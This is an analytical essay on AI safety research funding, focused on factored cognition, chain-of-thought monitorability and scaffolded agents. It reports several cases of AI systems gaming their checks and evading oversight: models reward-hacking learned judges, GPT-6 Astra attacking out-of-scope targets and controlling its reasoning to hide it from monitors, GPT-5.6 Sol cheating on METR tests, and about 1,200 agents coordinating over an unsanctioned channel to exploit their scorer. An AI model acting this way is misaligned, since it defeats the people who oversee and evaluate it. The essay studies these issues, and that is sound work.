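DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without human-written solutions. Simple rules rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook that covers the method, the model's responses grew longer and its answers improved during training.

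DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps and given up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, lists its reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.
- Using a model to judge the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model in training learns to please the judge without reasoning better.
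- The judge needs retraining, which complicates the whole process.

The third reason is that DeepSeek found the judge of the steps easier to game, whereas Ought had expected systems to game their final scores. Both can be right, because how easily a score can be gamed depends on who or what does the scoring. It is very hard to fool a rule that compares a number with the correct answer, but much easier to fool a model that decides whether a paragraph of reasoning looks sound, and perhaps a tired human judge too.

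DeepSeek's other results fit this explanation. It did use a learned judge to score how helpful R1's responses were, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model exploited the judge, so its scores could rise while its performance on complex reasoning fell. Ought predicted something close to this for tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Ought's short-term argument therefore still holds for policy, forecasting and conceptual research, but those tasks have not driven the recent progress in reasoning models.

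Ought was right that outcome-based training would win, and it took only about two years. Its explanation was less accurate. Reppert and colleagues blamed a lack of infrastructure, but outcome-based training won even though toolkits for combining model calls, such as LangChain, became hugely popular. Ought could fairly reply that LangChain helps developers run programs with many steps, not collect feedback on them, so the infrastructure it had in mind never arrived. I think the commenter gave a better explanation, which is that companies used outcome-based training because it was a cheap way to raise the scores they cared about.

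Training on answers created a problem that Ought would have recognised. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). For the final R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on examples of written reasoning, then added a reward for sticking to one language. DeepSeek had given up on judging whether each step was correct, but it still put some effort into making the steps readable.

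### Do separate contexts make reasoning more faithful?

Readable steps are useful for oversight only if they are faithful, that is, if they reflect how the model reached its answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured how much answering subquestions in separate contexts improves faithfulness, and what drawbacks this has, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023).

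Suppose a model is asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With ordinary chain of thought, it reasons to an answer in one piece of text. In a second method, it also writes one piece of text, but does so by writing and answering subquestions, such as when each band formed. In the third method, factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a separate call that doesn't include the original question. It can then use those answers to write further subquestions. The last call includes the original question and all the subquestions and their answers.

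The researchers gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and interfered in several ways with how it answered. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning, let it continue, and checked whether its final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer before the model started.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
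|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points. A model that saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning scored 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept only a third of the gain from chain of thought. But the model's answers depended much more on the reasoning it had written, and the user's suggestion misled it less than half as often.

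The result for suggestions is the more convincing of the two. The calls that answer the subquestions usually don't see the suggestion, so it has fewer chances to affect the final answer. It can still sway the calls that write the subquestions and the last call, because those see the original question. Asking subquestions in a single context gave no such protection and did worse than plain chain of thought, so separating the contexts seems to have helped here, rather than the question-and-answer format.

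The test with inserted mistakes is harder to interpret because a model that notices and corrects a mistake also keeps its original answer. Some of chain of thought's low score could therefore reflect good error correction. In a third test, which cut the reasoning short, the model with separate contexts again depended on more of its reasoning. The three methods did not clearly differ in a fourth test, where the correct answer to every worked example was "A".

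Radhakrishnan and colleagues also saw that the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and asked it again. They tested only one model, and nobody could inspect its internals to see how it actually reached its answers. The questions were also fairly easy. The model got 72.8% right with no examples and no written reasoning, so it often didn't need the reasoning. Current reasoning models work on much harder problems, so the effects may not be the same size for them.

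Still, this is the clearest safety result to come directly from factored cognition. The paper discusses Christiano's work on amplification and Ought's original hypothesis, software and 2023 paper as related work. It also shows that Ought's approach is less accurate than ordinary chain of thought, so a company that cares mainly about accuracy would choose chain of thought.

### Reading a model's reasoning

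The larger possible benefit is that a person or another model can read the long chains of thought that reasoning models write and look for signs of trouble. This doesn't require people to break problems into subquestions themselves. In July 2025, forty-odd researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere called this a new opportunity for AI safety. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), gave two reasons why it might work.

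The first is that models sometimes have to think in writing. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, in which information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a word fragment. Information can return from a later layer to an earlier one only if the model writes something down and then reads it. If a problem takes enough steps that each depend on the one before, the reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, which works as the model's memory. People can usually understand that text because models first learn from human writing.

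The second reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. This is less reliable, since a model could stop doing it, but it has already been useful. Models that exploited flaws in a test have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that a model can do harmful things that need little reasoning, and that it can write harmless reasoning while the part that matters stays hidden. They also listed several ways developers could lose the benefit, including new designs that reason without words and heavier training on outcomes, which doesn't specifically reward legible reasoning.

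Korbak and colleagues list process supervision itself among the dangers to monitorability. If developers reward reasoning for looking sound, a model may learn to write sound-looking reasoning whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. Ought used "process supervision" for both judging steps and training on them. The two can conflict, because a monitor gets more reliable evidence if nobody has trained the model to satisfy it. Korbak and colleagues still thought step-level training might improve a model's alignment enough to justify some loss of monitorability, and they asked for more research on the trade-off.

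Ought wanted developers to build systems from steps that people approved. Monitoring instead depends on developers leaving the steps mostly alone and watching what the model writes, which makes Ought's plan look less like a forerunner of current practice.

Reading models' chains of thought helped investigators in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said it was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*).

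Ought predicted in its 2022 essay that trouble with early advanced AI would make the advantages of supervising steps clear, and that people would then probably switch to it for the most important uses. OpenAI has made about half of that switch. After the attack, it extended automated monitoring, which includes reading chains of thought, to all tool use by its new model, GPT-6 Astra. It did not start rewarding the model for approved steps, and says it is fairly confident that its training puts no significant direct pressure on the reasoning.

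OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises another example, from tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute put Astra in a simulated cybersecurity challenge to see whether it would attack outside targets on the internet. When the rules did not mention internet access, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs. In a subset of runs chosen because this behaviour was more likely, the model's reasoning always addressed which targets were in scope, yet it often attacked out-of-scope targets anyway. Someone who saw only the actions might have concluded that the model had misunderstood the rules.

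### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

The same system card reports a "substantial decrease" in how much information monitors can get from Astra's chain of thought, compared with earlier models. OpenAI tested this by giving a second model, the monitor, Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both, and having it answer questions such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. With the reasoning alone, the monitor did worse on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. It also generally did worse on Astra when given both the reasoning and the actions.

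Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When Astra wrote at length, the gap mostly closed, but it remained in a few tests. On some health questions, for example, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra justified them on grounds that seemed independent of that opinion.

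Astra can also do longer tasks without a chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of task it can manage this way, measured by how long the task takes a person, may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the first of Korbak and colleagues' two reasons, because fewer tasks now require the model to reason in writing.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning when told to, for instance by avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one test, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it then answered correctly. A model with this much control could in principle write reasoning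 meant to mislead whoever reads it.

The problem may be less serious than the evidence for evasion suggests. Much of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. Astra did not seem able to hide reasoning that a task required inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to misbehaviour it can carry out without written reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra more likely than its predecessor to respect security and safety restrictions. In tests of deliberate sabotage, monitors that could see actions did much better than those that saw only the reasoning.

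The cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning is still unclear. Kahn reports that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that passes information through the same block of layers several times without turning it into text between passes. This makes a model cheaper to run but hides some of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the technique so that the reasoning stayed readable. OpenAI is quite confident that changes to the design did not cause the greater control. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the design and taking it further.

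OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls preserving this kind of monitoring a core goal of its research. In the system card, OpenAI is more cautious about whether it can do so. If later models decline in the same way, it expects to lose much of its confidence that its current monitoring can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking at alternatives, such as monitoring the model's internal activity directly. Outside researchers have proposed easy-to-run ways to track the problem. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), for example, a language model rates how legible the written reasoning is and how much of the necessary reasoning it covers.

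### Credit by the same standard

Any estimate of how much safety-funded research sped up chain of thought applies to the benefits as well as the harms. If the research brought chain-of-thought prompting forward by at most a few weeks, it brought readable reasoning forward by about the same amount. Having readable reasoning a few weeks earlier in 2020 or 2022 is worth very little to safety, because the monitors that use it came later.

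But decomposition research could also have helped by persuading people to read the reasoning and keep it readable. The evidence from the four tests of influence is mixed. Christiano and Ought were early in arguing that people should be able to inspect a model's steps, but Korbak and colleagues cite neither Ought nor Christiano's work on amplification. They credit the discovery of chain of thought to Reynolds and McDonell (2021), Kojima and colleagues (2022) and Wei and colleagues. They do cite the DeepMind and OpenAI experiments on step-level feedback, but as examples of a practice that might make reasoning less faithful.

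The overlap in people is much stronger than it was for the Google papers. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on amplification, and Owain Evans, who sat on Ought's board, both co-wrote the 2025 paper. Geoffrey Irving worked on the DeepMind experiment, Bowen Baker on the OpenAI one, and Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger on the test of separate contexts. Some of them probably learned to value readable steps from factored cognition. But AI safety is a small field, so any paper with this many of its researchers would include several with a connection to Ought.

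The last test is how soon others would have thought of reading a model's reasoning. Once a model writes pages of reasoning before it acts, reading them is an obvious precaution, and a company investigating a failure would do it without any theory of oversight. It is less obvious that developers should avoid training on what they read, but factored cognition contributed little to that idea, and its proponents originally recommended nearly the opposite.

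So credit is easiest to defend for smaller contributions. Ought made a clear argument, and its forecast about outcome-based training came true. Its ideas also contributed to two good experiments, one on step-level feedback and one on separate contexts. DeepMind and Anthropic employed most of the researchers who ran these experiments, so a funder who backed Ought can claim only part of the credit. Likewise, that funder bears only part of the responsibility for what OpenAI's safety team did with WebGPT.

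Someone may still believe that Christiano's conversations inside OpenAI were decisive in getting the company to build models that reason in words. If that is true, the research contributed more to both capabilities and safety. It would have sped up the most important advance in AI reasoning, and it would also have helped create the record investigators relied on after the Hugging Face attack.

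## Is faster progress on scaffolded agents harmful?

Speeding up scaffolded agents probably does less harm than speeding up AI in general, and it may do no harm at all. Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that such agents are a relatively safe kind of powerful AI. He also thought early progress on them would slow later progress, when time would matter more. The safety argument has weakened since then because companies train their models on outcomes. The timing argument may still be right, but it depends on numbers nobody has measured.

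### Christiano's argument

Christiano was writing for ARC Evals, the team at his nonprofit that had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. He wanted the team to publish more about what agents could do, although the details might help developers build better ones. He thought this cost was small, for four reasons:

1. If two AI systems are equally capable, one built from a weaker model in a readable scaffold is safer than one larger model trained end to end, meaning trained as a whole to produce good results.
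2. Companies had spent far more on larger models than on agents, so agents still had many easy improvements left.
3. Developers can make each easy improvement only once. Speeding up agents by a day now would therefore give back about half a day later.
4. A day when AI is very powerful is worth perhaps twice as much to safety as a day now.

The timing argument is independent of the safety claim. Christiano said he would be ambivalent about speeding up agents even if their design did nothing for safety. He also described his post as an outline of his view rather than a convincing case for it.

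### Are scaffolded agents safer?

Suppose a company wants an AI system to run its advertising. It could train one large model on how much each campaign sells, and the model might learn to mislead customers because that works. Or it could put a smaller model in a scaffold that asks for a list of tasks, works through them and records each step. Christiano preferred scaffolds for several reasons:

- The model picks each step by guessing what a person would do or approve of, so nobody has to give it a measurable target that it could learn to game.
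- With a better scaffold, a weaker model can do the same job. Christiano thought weaker models were less likely to behave well in training while secretly pursuing other aims.
- People can read what passes between the parts, so they have more chances to spot a problem and fix it.
- Models that reason in steps could help people train stronger models they can trust, which was also the hope behind iterated amplification.

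One commenter doubted that agents needed any help, since companies would build them by default. Christiano replied that the world would be safer if it reached the same level of capability with better agents and smaller models. He was making a big assumption that capability would stay the same. A company that gets a better scaffold can keep using its largest model and end up with a more capable system. The safety benefit then has to outweigh the risk from the extra capability, and a comparison of equally capable systems can't show whether it does.

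Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the most detailed objection. He thought Christiano's description of agents was too narrow to fit even the systems of 2023. He pointed out that AutoGPT didn't really work, and he knew of no realistic task on which splitting up the work did better than a good prompt. He expected developers to improve agents by training them end to end in complicated game-like environments, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The models would then do more of their planning internally, where people couldn't read it. Habryka considered this one of the worst approaches for building AI that people could align.

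Another commenter offered Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, as a counterexample. Tests by its developers showed that several parts of its scaffold improved its play. Habryka agreed that it was a good example but still suspected that OpenAI would solve the same problem mostly with reinforcement learning and a much simpler scaffold.

Christiano responded by predicting that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference to how well agents worked. He expected models trained this way to keep reasoning in steps that people could at least superficially follow, and to keep using software the way people do. He also gave a 50% chance that splitting a task among model calls that can't see the whole problem would help about as much as chain of thought.

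Habryka was right about the most important point, because outcome-based training has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning models. Splitting tasks into parts has helped less than Christiano hoped. In the tests described earlier, separate contexts lowered accuracy and subagents made no clear difference. But Christiano was largely right that models trained on outcomes would keep writing out reasoning that people can follow, even if GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's.

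Christiano's own plan for training agents, which resembled iterated amplification, used process supervision, in which rewards depend on an overseer's opinion of each action. A commenter noted that an agent might still learn to exploit an overseer that was itself a language model. Companies mostly chose outcome-based training instead of process supervision, so their scaffolds contain models that have learned to get high scores.

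### Agency from scaffolds and from training

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who sat on Ought's board, explained in 2023 why it matters where an agent gets its ability to make plans and carry them out. When a scaffold supplies this ability, one prompt can state the goal in words, others can turn the goal into subgoals, and the model can write out its plans. People can then read the plans and rewrite the goal.

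Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, can produce the same ability as scaffolding without anyone seeing how. If developers keep whichever version does best at a task, they may select a model that pursues goals well and not know what those goals are. Cotton-Barratt found this scary, and he worried about systems that combine fine-tuning with scaffolding. If training has given a model its own goals, it may have reason to misrepresent its thinking, and people can then trust the text in the scaffold less.

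He therefore suggested training models for local qualities, such as truthful answers, and leaving larger goals to the scaffold. He also warned that automatically testing many scaffolds on a fixed set of tasks might select for hidden goals too. ReCreate, the 2026 system in which one agent improves another's scaffold, comes close to this kind of testing, although it changes prompts and code that people can read.

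Cotton-Barratt knew that competition might defeat his plan. The AI researcher Richard Sutton had observed that general methods using more computing power keep outperforming methods with built-in human knowledge. Cotton-Barratt replied that developers could use the extra computing power to search only among readable scaffolds. They might accept a small loss in performance to keep their systems transparent, and he thought the field might agree on norms against the riskier kinds of selection. Those norms would have discouraged something like training models on the outcomes of long tasks.

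The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who co-wrote a similar case for language-model agents, accepted that some agents might be no safer than systems trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and argued only that people can build safer ones. That may well be true, but a funder needs to know which kind companies will build if progress speeds up.

### Cheating and unsanctioned messages in 2026

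Later evidence contradicts Christiano's 2023 prediction that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. In June 2026, the research nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ReAct scaffold and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in that scaffold (METR 2026). The model exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the task ruled out.

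METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

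METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate could be anywhere from 13 to 11,400 hours. OpenAI also had to approve the post before METR published it, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The main finding doesn't depend on a precise estimate, because a model that took readable steps in a simple scaffold still cheated often enough to make the measurement nearly useless.

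The cause of the cheating is less clear. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Training may matter more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If they did, the cheating would be stronger evidence for Habryka's and Cotton-Barratt's worries about training than against scaffolds.

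METR's August report on the Hugging Face incident is a bigger problem for the idea that people can supervise an agent by reading what its parts send each other. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how the agents delegated work to each other to learn how to exploit the system that scored them. Christiano's safety argument assumes that people design the channels between an agent's parts, but these agents used a channel their developers had not intended.

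The investigators could read the messages but didn't have time to read them all by hand. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the hacking, and were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Cotton-Barratt had expected agents to produce a vast amount of text and thought people could partly automate the reading. The investigation suggests that this is possible, but that people then have to trust the model that does the reading. A METR employee who did not work on the report said that the agents had developed their own dialect, which could make later messages harder to follow.

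Neither report tests whether a scaffolded agent is safer than an equally capable model with no readable steps. Such a model might have cheated just as much and left less evidence. METR found it partly reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt and that OpenAI caught and reported it. One reason it gave was that OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought. METR also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

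The 2026 evidence therefore weakens Christiano's claims that scaffolded agents would mostly avoid gaming their scores and that people would control how the agents' parts communicate. It doesn't contradict his more basic claim that readable steps are safer than unreadable ones. But that claim gives funders much less reason to welcome faster progress on agents if better agents also lead companies to train more powerful models on outcomes.

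### How much time comes back

Christiano's timing argument concerns an "overhang" of easy improvements that nobody has made yet. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, a small extra investment could suddenly make AI much more capable. Christiano thought it safer to make these improvements gradually while models were still fairly weak.

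The same can happen with hardware. If AI companies buy every available chip this year, they can train larger models next year, but to grow further they have to wait for manufacturers to make more chips, and after that for new factories. Buying early brings some progress forward but leaves less room for fast growth later.

Christiano guessed that clawback, the share of lost time regained in this way, was 0.5 for improvements to agents, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. The average across all forms of progress has to be zero, because if everything happens a day earlier, dangerous AI also arrives a day earlier. He expected clawback to be positive in neglected areas, where investment can easily grow later, and negative in areas that already get a lot of investment. He thought it was probably above zero for all software progress, and well below zero for more or better computing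 hardware.

The research on scaffolds above suggests that clawback varies a lot between improvements. If a grant brings forward a pipeline that newer models soon make obsolete, dangerous systems don't arrive sooner, so clawback is close to 1. But if a company trains later models on an agent's successful runs, the early start may carry over to those models, and clawback could be much lower.

### The cost of one day

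Suppose a grant makes agents reach their next level of capability one day early. People lose one day to prepare, which counts as 1. Later progress is then slower, so they regain *r* days, where *r* is the clawback. If each later day is worth *w* times as much as a present day, the regained time is worth *r* × *w*. The net cost, in present days, is

1 − *r* × *w*.

With Christiano's guesses, *r* = 0.5 and *w* = 2, the net harm is 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Dangerous AI still arrives half a day sooner, but the half day people regain is worth as much as the full day they lost. A negative number in the table below means the acceleration is beneficial.

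| Clawback (*r*) | A later day is worth the same (*w* = 1) | Twice as much (*w* = 2) | Four times as much (*w* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |

At *w* = 2, the net effect of a day of acceleration ranges from a loss of one day to a gain worth 0.8 days across Christiano's range for clawback. His argument therefore doesn't establish whether speeding up agents is good or bad. But anyone who counts every day of acceleration as a full day lost is assuming that clawback is zero or that later time is worthless.

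Christiano thought later time would be more valuable because researchers would take the risks more seriously and could study failures in systems much like the ones they feared. He expected an even larger effect for policy work. He thought one extra day in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. Two more doublings would make *w* equal to 4 for policy, so acceleration would be harmful only if clawback were below 0.25.

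He wasn't persuaded by the objection that a small group of altruists does most of the useful policy research and won't work much harder when AI becomes more powerful. His reason was that both the amount and quality of this research had already grown. He also expected AI systems to do much of the later safety work, which would make later days more productive but harder to regain. He thought these two effects cancelled out.

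The regained time also helps only if people are still around to use it. One commenter noticed that the argument seems to assume the next jump in capabilities is very unlikely to be catastrophic. If there is a 10% chance that people can't use any of the regained time, *w* falls from 2 to 1.8, and the net loss at *r* = 0.5 rises from zero to 0.1 days.

Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, but he said he would "strongly discourage" people from pursuing them to make AI safer. He thought safety researchers would add little, because capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements. He also thought better agents would attract investment in AI generally, leaving less time to react to its risks. His argument therefore gives funders reason to worry less when safety research speeds up agents as a side effect, but little reason to fund agents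 directly.

### If slowing down is always good

Some people think slowing AI progress helps whenever it happens. Habryka took this view when Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, surveyed AI safety researchers. Her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) quotes him as confident that "slowing things down is good" in general. He was not very convinced by the argument that today's humanity is better placed to handle the arrival of very powerful AI.

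People with this view can set *w* close to 1 in the formula. Each day of acceleration then loses 1 − *r* days, so it is harmful unless people regain all of the lost time. Even with clawback of 0.9, there is a loss of a tenth of a day.

One good argument for a low *w* is that some preparation takes years and can't be rushed at the end. A new researcher needs time to learn the field, and an experiment may have to wait for the results of an earlier one. Another week in 2022 might have let someone start a long project that couldn't be finished in the final months before dangerous AI, however many people were willing to help by then. Christiano acknowledged that some work depends on time, but his guess of *w* = 2 implies that this matters less than having better systems to study and more people paying attention.

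### If early success attracts lasting investment

The timing argument would also fail if an early success made later progress faster instead of slower. Cotra warned that research on what language models can do might reveal commercial uses and attract more investment, though she expected the benefits to outweigh this risk. If a company builds a data centre because of an impressive agent, it will still have the data centre when it trains its next model, and many students who start working on AI for the same reason will stay in the field for years.

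Clawback is negative if speeding up agents also speeds up later progress. Suppose speeding up agents by one day brings later progress forward by another quarter of a day. If later days count double (*w* = 2), the total loss is 1 − (−0.25 × 2), or 1.5 days. Anyone who thinks later days are more valuable should worry more about this possibility, because *w* also multiplies the extra lost time.

Christiano had heard this objection but thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it. He argued that the people most excited about scaling up AI were already short of computing power, money and trained staff, so exciting more people would have a limited effect. But he said the question wasn't straightforward and that he hadn't really seen anyone lay out the opposing case.

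Experience can also carry over without extra money. Another commenter argued that developers who work on agents now will be better at building them when more powerful models arrive. Developers who start later would still have to learn these skills, but they would have better models to learn with. The earlier developers' experience would therefore reduce clawback without necessarily making it negative.

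We can't tell from the 2026 incidents how large clawback is, because nobody can observe how fast agents would have improved without the earlier work. The incidents offer slightly more evidence about the value of later time. Mother Jones reports that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents intensified the debate about AI risk in San Francisco and Washington, and that OpenAI slowed some of its research and strengthened its security. Christiano expected roughly this reaction to more capable systems. But Cotra, who co-wrote METR's August report, expected extremely rapid progress over the following six months and wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late. If she is right, later days may be very valuable, but people may have few left.

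Christiano's clawback estimate also applied to agents in 2023, when he thought they were neglected. AI companies now run agents on a large scale and use them in their own research, so fewer easy improvements are likely to be left for later. By his reasoning, an improvement to agents made today should have lower clawback than one made in 2022. A funder who uses a clawback of 0.5 to judge Ought's early grants should therefore use a lower figure for a new grant.

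## How have funders handled the risk so far?

When Open Philanthropy funded Ought between 2018 and 2020, it published no assessment of whether the work might also advance AI capabilities. By 2023 it took the risk seriously enough to survey AI safety researchers before funding tests of language-model agents. Since then, funders have mostly managed the risk by limiting what applicants can propose or by trusting the people who choose the grants. When funders have explained why they accept the risk, they have not estimated how much sooner their grants might lead to a new capability.

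### Three grants to Ought

Open Philanthropy gave Ought three grants for general support, which means Ought did not have to spend them on a particular project:

| Award date | Amount | Who handled it | Reasons published |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | $525,000 | Programme officer Daniel Dewey | Four, listed below |
| November 2019 | $1,000,000 over two years | Dewey | One sentence calling the research relevant to AI alignment |
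| January 2020 | $1,593,333 | A committee, which set the amount by combining its members' judgements | Much the same pros and cons as before |

These total about $3.1 million, though the 2020 figure is uncertain. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists $1,593,333, but Good Ventures, which funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $1,333,333 under the same title. Another donor may have covered the remaining $260,000, but neither organisation explains the difference.

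In 2019 Open Philanthropy published almost no reasoning, so the 2018 write-up is the only detailed account of why it backed Ought. In it, Open Philanthropy gave four reasons:

- It considered research on deliberation and amplification important for AI safety, and neglected.
- Paul Christiano was excited by Ought's plan, and Open Philanthropy trusted his judgement.
- The plan seemed flexible, and Stuhlmüller seemed ready to change it if problems came up.
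- There were small signs that Ought was well run, such as a link to the Stanford researcher Noah Goodman and a place in a start-up accelerator.

Christiano, who had invented iterated amplification, was advising Open Philanthropy on technical matters while also giving Ought a grant of his own. Open Philanthropy's reliance on him was understandable, because few people knew the subject as well in 2018. But it meant that Ought's two funders were not really making independent judgements, so if Christiano had underestimated the risk of spillover, his error would have affected both grants.

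The write-up doesn't mention spillover. Open Philanthropy's staff may have discussed it privately, and in 2018 it was hard to foresee that language models would soon be able to use these techniques. This was easier to foresee by January 2020, because Ought had already tested whether language models could write decompositions.

Open Philanthropy planned to ask at its annual check-ins whether other researchers were noticing Ought's work or building on it, which could have revealed spillover. Ought intended to publish its code and progress online, so others could easily find and use them. But Open Philanthropy seems to have treated such interest purely as a sign of success. It published no plan for what to do if the people building on the work mainly wanted more capable products.

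The omission probably did little damage, because Ought's tools sped up the development of agent scaffolds by a few weeks at most. Open Philanthropy could not have known that when it made the grants.

### Asking other researchers first

In 2023 Open Philanthropy wanted to fund harder tests of what language-model agents could do in the real world. Ajeya Cotra, who led the project, expected it to bring superhuman AI closer, partly because good tests might help developers improve their systems. She thought the benefits outweighed this harm, because the results could convince people that superhuman AI was close, if it was, and help companies and governments tie precautions to what AI could do.

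Before going ahead, Cotra surveyed other people working on AI risk to guard against the *unilateralist's curse*. This is the tendency for a harmful project to go ahead when any one of several people can start it, because the most optimistic person decides. Suppose ten funders are considering a project that would do slightly more harm than good, and each has a 20% chance of mistakenly thinking it worthwhile. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A funder can reduce this risk by asking what the others think and declining if most of them would decline.

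Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for several years. Thirty replied. Setting aside what else Open Philanthropy could do with its time and money, they judged the proposal as follows:

| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive or leaning positive | 25 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |
| No idea | 4 |

Their first reactions were more mixed. Sixteen liked the idea, 11 felt torn, and the other three disliked it or had no strong instinct.

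Even if all 17 people who didn't answer had opposed the proposal, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour. How those 47 people were chosen is a bigger problem. One commenter objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey, since Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field and had picked the recipients herself. Cotra's request also opened with "I want to launch", and the survey was not anonymous. The commenter took no position on whether the proposal was a good idea.

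This objection is fair, because researchers who might need a grant from Open Philanthropy had a reason to be agreeable, but it is hard to say how much that changed the result. Cotra had tried to represent the field's main sectors and schools of thought, including academics, company staff and policy specialists, and 25 of the 30 rated the independence of their views at four or five out of five. But that question was about whether they deferred to other people's opinions, and someone can have a firm opinion and still hesitate to tell a funder.

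A survey also does little to reveal a mistake that its respondents share. Three of the eight people who let Cotra publish their individual answers had done research closely related to decomposition, and all three were in favour. Buck Shlegeris had co-written the 2018 paper on amplification, Jonathan Uesato had led DeepMind's comparison of feedback on steps and answers, and Evan Hubinger had worked on the test of separate contexts. They were well qualified to judge, but people who have spent years on similar work may underestimate its risks in similar ways.

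Cotra is married to Christiano, whose nonprofit ran ARC Evals, and the proposal called for work similar to that team's. She disclosed this and barred ARC Evals from applying.

### Soares's and Habryka's reservations

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, was among those who answered "no idea". He accepted that people probably need to know what AI can do, but he saw a good chance that the tests would miss the real dangers and give a false sense of security. He thought even a perfect test wouldn't help much, because nobody had a workable plan for responding to a bad result. He would have preferred immediate work on hard limits on AI capabilities.

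His objection is less about spillover than about the benefits meant to justify it. If a test doesn't change what anyone does, even a small acceleration of AI capabilities outweighs the test's benefits.

Oliver Habryka leaned positive but thought much depended on what the money would buy. He opposed spending $5 million to train advanced models in a large variety of game environments, but thought smaller projects that fine-tuned existing models for less than $1 million were probably good on balance. His answer comes close to a usable rule, in which funders consider whether a grant pays to make agents more capable and how much it pays. The survey asked only whether the proposal was good or bad, so its results don't show how large a project the respondents would have accepted.

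### Two grants to people who build agents

Open Philanthropy opened its call for agent benchmarks in November 2023, offering between $300,000 and $3 million per project. It closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million. It acknowledged in the call that the benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI but judged that the benefits outweighed the risk.

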